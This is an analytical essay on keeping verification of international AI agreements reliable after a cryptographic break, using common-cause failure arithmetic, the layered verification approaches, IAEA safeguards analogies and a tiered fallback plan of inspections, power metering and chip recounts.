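Replacing a broken algorithm can take years, and the regulator still has to judge compliance in the meantime. To do so, it needs evidence from checks that did not rely on that algorithm. Harack and colleagues consider every verification tool imperfect and recommend combining tools so that each makes up for another's weaknesses. This layering works only if the tools fail for different reasons.

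### When a second check helps

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of violations. If they fail independently, both miss only 1% of violations (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that half of each check's failures have the same cause, such as a signature algorithm that both use and that the developer has learned to forge. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. If *c* is the chance of the shared cause, and *q* is the chance that a check fails for a reason of its own when the shared cause is absent, then

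P(both fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*².

With *c* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.053, each check still fails 10% of the time, but both fail about 5.3% of the time. The second check removes about half of the failures instead of nine-tenths.

A third check with the same weakness would lower the figure only to 5.0%, and adding more such checks could never bring it below 5%. A third check that fails just as often, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to 0.5%. A shared weakness also makes passing both checks weaker evidence of compliance. If the regulator initially puts the chance of a violation at 5%, as in the earlier example, a developer that passes both checks has a 0.05% chance of being in violation if the checks are independent and a 0.28% chance if they share the weakness.

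Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal a shared dependency, because each check fails 10% of the time with or without one. The regulator has to list what each check depends on and look for anything that appears more than once. The developer can make the same list and will concentrate on the shared items.

### Six approaches and the cryptography they need

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six approaches, each meant to handle all four verification tasks: confirming that the work a developer declares is the work it did, testing whether that work follows the rules, detecting undeclared work in known data centres, and finding hidden data centres.

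| Approach | How it works | Cryptography it needs | What survives if signatures fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign what they run | Signatures, certificates and hashes, often encryption | Almost nothing |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Keys to read any encrypted traffic; signatures if the tap sends its records over a network | Records that inspectors collect from a sealed tap |
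| Analog sensors | Meters measure power and other physical signs, and the verifier reruns parts of the declared work | Hashes to fix what the developer declared; signatures if the readings travel over a network | Readings taken on site, and the reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | A hash, to match what an employee saw with what the verifier received | Almost everything |
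| Interviews | The verifier questions employees and compares their answers | The same | Almost everything |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Secure communications of their own | Most of it |

The paper does not specify a signature algorithm for the taps, sensors or cameras, so those entries follow from what each device has to do. Even the whistleblower programme uses some cryptography in one version. An employee reads the employer's declaration on a supervised computer, and the verifier takes only a hash of it to check that the employer submitted the same text elsewhere.

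Separate layers of oversight can easily end up relying on the same cryptography by accident. Suppose the engineers who build the chips, the network taps and the security cameras all choose the same elliptic-curve signature because it is compact and every supplier supports it. A developer that could forge this signature and controlled the cables leaving its building could send false usage reports, replace the taps' records for the same hours and substitute old footage of a server room from which it had removed chips. The regulator would have three sources that agreed, and would feel more certain than if it had only one.

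Giving each kind of device a different algorithm would prevent this failure. Using a hybrid scheme in every device would also help, but it would not protect against failures in other things the devices might share, such as a software library, a certificate authority, an update server or the program the regulator uses to check all the signatures.

### Are the approaches independent?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes its six approaches as "largely independent". There is a good argument for this, since altering a chip's firmware does not change the reading on an electricity meter or stop an employee from talking. The approaches can also protect one another, because anyone who tampers with chips needs accomplices, who might talk. An interviewee with chip manufacturing experience said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

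The three technical approaches are less independent of one another. The paper acknowledges that they share security challenges, and suggests that these may have shared solutions. But if chips, taps and analysis computers all use the same open-source root of trust, a flaw in it affects all three. Taps and sensors may also send their data to the same trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured. The chips' records could go there too. In that case, anyone who compromised the cluster could falsify the result of every technical check.

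The chips also can't deal with hidden data centres on their own. The proposed solution is a chip that refuses to run forbidden work, but older chips lack this feature. The verifier would first have to find chip factories and older clusters by other means, so the paper counts this part of the approach as only partly redundant.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and some intelligence work all depend on the same insiders. If each of 50 insiders independently had a 2% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. With ten insiders, it would be 18%. A government could make it much lower by picking ten loyal people and watching them closely, and the same precautions would defeat interviews and foreign spying. Automation could weaken all three approaches by reducing the number of insiders. The paper counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's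 Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and warns that AI systems may take over much of their work.

"Largely independent" layers are therefore a reasonable design goal, but nobody has measured how independent they are, and most of the technical layers do not exist yet. A regulator planning for a cryptographic break would do better to count all devices that report electronically as one layer and all people who report in person as another. It can count a device separately once someone has shown that it shares no algorithm, code or keys with the others, or once inspectors read it on site.

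### Checks that need little cryptography

| Check | What it can reveal | Main cost | Main blind spot | Risk to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Undeclared chips, hidden rooms, broken seals | Trained staff and travel | Sites that nobody knows about, and what the chips compute | Inspectors remember what they see |
| Physical seals | Whether someone opened or moved a server | Staff time to examine them | Tampering stays unnoticed until the next visit | Low |
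| Chip counts | Missing or extra chips | Records from the factory to the scrapyard | Chips sold before the records began | Shows total computing capacity |
| Power measurement | Whether many chips were working | A few meters per site, or one for every chip | What the chips computed, and power from unmetered generators | Shows when large training runs took place |
| Interviews | Accounts that contradict one another | Staff time | Loyal employees who lie well | Employees may say too much |
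| Whistleblower protection | Violations that insiders know about | Rewards, protection and safe meeting places | Small, loyal teams | Reports may include trade secrets |

Power is the most useful of these against a hidden training run because nobody can run thousands of chips without it. An H100 uses up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full power need about 7 megawatts, or about 168,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That is about 47 times the daily consumption that Ansari gives for training BLOOM, a language model from 2022. In the compute example, a data centre with 20,000 chips reported only about a third of the chip-hours it could have provided. If its meter showed nearly full power all month, the regulator would have good reason to ask why, even if every signature was valid.

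The meter cannot show what the chips were doing. Ansari points out that climate simulations and financial modelling can look like AI training, and found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. The meter is also imprecise. If the regulator could estimate chip-hours only to within 10%, the data centre could hide 1.44 million chip-hours a month, enough to complete a training run at the threshold in just under five months. A regulator could use such a meter to catch a developer who trains quickly, but would need another method to detect one who spreads the run over several months.

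Even a simple seal can be expensive to use. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, photographs a metal cup seal before using it. Months or years later an inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters, where staff open it and check that it is the same one. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the material costs perhaps a dollar, but that inspectors cannot verify the seal in the field and the examinations occupy about two members of staff. Their judgement is also partly subjective. A skilled metalworker might be able to forge such a seal, but a mathematical discovery would not help.

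Whistleblowers need to be able to report violations without their employer noticing or stopping them. Ordinary secure messaging is not enough if the employer films its staff or has tampered with their computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier keep a secure office nearby and that the developer send relevant employees there regularly. If every visit is the same length, the employer cannot tell who reported something. Paying whistleblowers can also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them a share of the resulting fines, awarded about $600 million in 2023. But rewards also tempt people to invent violations, so the paper proposes paying only for reports that someone else can confirm. It advises against developing better lie detectors for interviews because governments could misuse them.

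Human checks are a poor substitute for cryptography for verifying what a secret model can do, because inspectors remember what they see. A regulator whose cryptography fails will therefore have to ask developers to accept more intrusion or less certainty for a time.

### What nuclear safeguards do

The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its basic method, according to Nuclear Engineering International, is accountancy, supported by seals and surveillance. Inspectors measure the material themselves and compare the result with what the state declared. Seals and surveillance show that nothing has changed between visits, which saves inspectors from repeating slow, complicated measurements, as Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear research centre, explains.

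Much of the IAEA's surveillance runs unattended and depends on cryptography. The agency describes a network of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Its newer cameras protect their pictures with three layers of cryptography and several kinds of physical tamper detection. In *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, Coram, Hymel and colleagues warn that an opponent who could alter or insert messages from such devices might prevent inspectors from checking a state's declarations. They consider managing the keys the hard part.

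The agency also combines devices that measure different things. Cameras can record movement but not radiation, so the IAEA adds unattended radiation detectors. It cannot sign pictures from the analog cameras it has to use amid intense radiation, so in 2013 it began testing a physical substitute, a chip that detects changes in a camera's wiring, according to *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (2014).

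For material that is hard to measure again, the IAEA uses dual containment and surveillance. Two devices cover each plausible route for removing the material, and they must work independently and share no way of failing or being tampered with. A seal and a camera are a typical pair. A camera and a radiation detector rely on different physics, but if both signed their data with the same algorithm, a forger who broke that algorithm could defeat both. An AI agreement that adopted the IAEA's rule would have to apply it to algorithms and keys as well as hardware.

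Computation, unlike nuclear material, leaves no stock that inspectors can measure afterwards. If a camera fails in a nuclear store, inspectors can measure the material again to find out whether any is missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the IAEA responds to some ambiguous findings by re-establishing a facility's inventory in this way, which is slow and costly. But inspectors can count 20,000 chips and still not know what they did last month, and that many chips could finish a training run at the threshold in about 14 days. The regulator therefore needs independent records, such as power readings, from both before and after the break.

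### A fallback plan

A fallback plan is a set of rules, agreed in advance, for what the parties do when they can no longer trust a cryptographic tool. Agreeing on the rules afterwards would be much harder, because each side would then know which rules favoured it. The IAEA also needs prior agreement. Under the safeguards agreement that *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) summarises, the agency may attach seals and install its own cameras if the parties have agreed to this and specified it in supplementary documents.

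If every party has to agree to declare a cryptographic break, a state exploiting the break can block the declaration. But if any party can declare one alone, it can use a false alarm to shut down a rival's computers. The parties could avoid both problems by linking the severity of the response to the strength of the evidence. Any party could trigger precautions that cause little disruption, while more disruptive ones would require a public demonstration of the break or a majority vote of a technical panel.

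The parties can also prepare a test that makes a demonstrated break easy to recognise. For elliptic-curve signatures, they could derive a public key by hashing an agreed sentence. Nobody would know the matching private key, because the public key would not have been computed from one. A valid signature under that public key would prove that someone could forge signatures without stealing a key, although the lack of one would not prove that forgery is impossible.

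A system fails closed if it stops when it cannot verify something, and fails open if it continues. Chips that need usage licences fail closed, which protects the agreement if the licences stop arriving. But if someone learns to forge licences, their chips keep working, and withdrawing the compromised key stops only honest users' chips.

Idling 20,000 H100s for a month costs $28.8 million at $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses in one of its estimates. If the regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer is exploiting the break, a one-month halt is worth its cost only if it would prevent more than $2.9 billion in harm. A halt may therefore be justified for a possible violation with catastrophic consequences, but not for a late report about a medical model.

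The regulator can treat evidence and machines differently. It can stop accepting the broken signature as proof at once, which costs little, and let most computers continue. One possible plan has three levels:

| What is known | Signed reports | Chips | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credible claim that nobody has confirmed | Still accepted, with timestamps from an unrelated scheme | Keep running | Inspectors collect power readings in person |
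| A demonstrated break, with no sign that anyone has used it | Accepted only with other support | Existing services continue, and new large training runs wait | Inspectors at all large sites, and a fresh count |
| Evidence that someone has used it | Rejected | The suspected site stops | A full investigation |

One practical advantage of a complete halt is that the regulator can check it without cryptography, because a data centre that has stopped draws far less power and gives off far less heat. It is much harder to confirm that a data centre is running only its permitted services.

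**Temporary inspections.** Inspectors have to arrive within days because 20,000 chips could finish a forbidden run quickly. They can read the meters and taps on site while the owner watches, as IAEA inspectors do, so forged network data would not mislead them. Between visits, each device could use a backup secret key, shared only with the regulator, to add a message authentication code to its reports. This code is a tag that only someone with the same key can create or check. Good codes of this kind depend on a hash function or symmetric cipher, so they would survive a break in public-key signatures. They would not convince third parties, because the regulator could have made the tags itself.

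Inspectors can recount the chips in person. Servers with H100s usually hold eight chips, so 20,000 chips fill 2,500 servers. If checking a server takes two minutes, six inspectors can finish in about 14 hours. They can compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records if the regulator already has a copy. Similar records helped Estonia recover from its faulty identity cards. The inspectors can also issue new keys to the chips during the visit, since they can see which chip is receiving each key.

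Counting models is less reliable. The regulator can ask the developer to rehash every declared model with a sound function, and then check samples of the files. But a model with 400 billion parameters can fit on a pocket-sized drive, so no inspection can rule out that the developer has kept an undeclared copy. The new count therefore gives the regulator a starting point for declared models only.

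A report that depends only on the broken signature should count neither for nor against the developer. Counting it in the developer's favour would benefit forgers, while counting it against the developer could let a rival strip an honest company of its compliance record. Reports can keep their value if they are independently dated to before the break or supported by other evidence. In the earlier example, a developer whose signed reports have become worthless is back to a 5% chance of being in violation. If it also passed a check with a crude power meter that misses one violator in ten and never accuses the innocent, the chance is about 0.5%, which restores most of the assurance the regulator lost.

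Some doubts will remain, and the regulator needs steps between ignoring them and accusing someone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes asking for clarification, then investigating the site or activity more closely, then using more intrusive methods, and in extreme cases demanding that clusters stop during the investigation. It cites arms control studies that recommend a permanent commission of experts where the parties can settle ambiguities before they lead to accusations.

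The plan must also define when the emergency ends, for example once 95% of the chips have new keys. Otherwise a party that likes having inspectors in its rival's data centres has a reason to prolong it. The regulator could test whether the inspectors and their records are good enough by ignoring all signed data from one site for a week each year.

### Whether the extra layers are worth it

Each layer costs money, intrudes on the developer and gives an attacker another target. The strongest network taps would require engineers to redesign hardware next to the chips. Replacing insecure chips would cost far more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates $120 billion for four million H100s.

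The intrusion is a more basic problem, because a spy can steal a secret through any one layer, while a cheat has to get past all of them to hide a violation. Suppose each layer has a 1% chance per year of leaking a developer's model weights, and the leaks are independent. With six layers, the chance of at least one leak is 5.9% a year. False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each layer raises a false alarm about an honest developer in 2% of years, six layers will raise at least one in about 11% of years.

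Each new layer adds much less benefit than the last. If the initial probability of a violation is 5% and independent layers each miss 10% of violators, passing one layer reduces that probability to about 0.5%, passing two to 0.05% and passing three to 0.005%. Each layer adds about as much leakage risk as the last but removes only a tenth as much uncertainty. These figures are illustrative, but the pattern is a reason to prefer two or three layers that work differently over six that overlap.

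Some precautions against spying increase the risk that devices will all fail in the same way. The paper suggests reassuring the inspected party by having all sides use the same simple, open device design and take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. These measures make a hidden microphone or transmitter less likely, but with a shared design, one undiscovered flaw would affect every site in every country. Two approved designs from unrelated teams would reduce that danger but take roughly twice as much work to examine.

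The number of layers worth having depends on the opponent. Harack considers existing TEEs probably good enough for ordinary commercial models, so a domestic regulator might add only power records and whistleblower protection, which are fairly cheap and need no new chips. A treaty between rivals would need more, but not all of it has to operate continuously. The parties can agree on inspection rights, keep trained staff and store spare seals without using them every month. Until an inspection takes place, the developer reveals few secrets, but anyone cheating still has to allow for the possibility of one.
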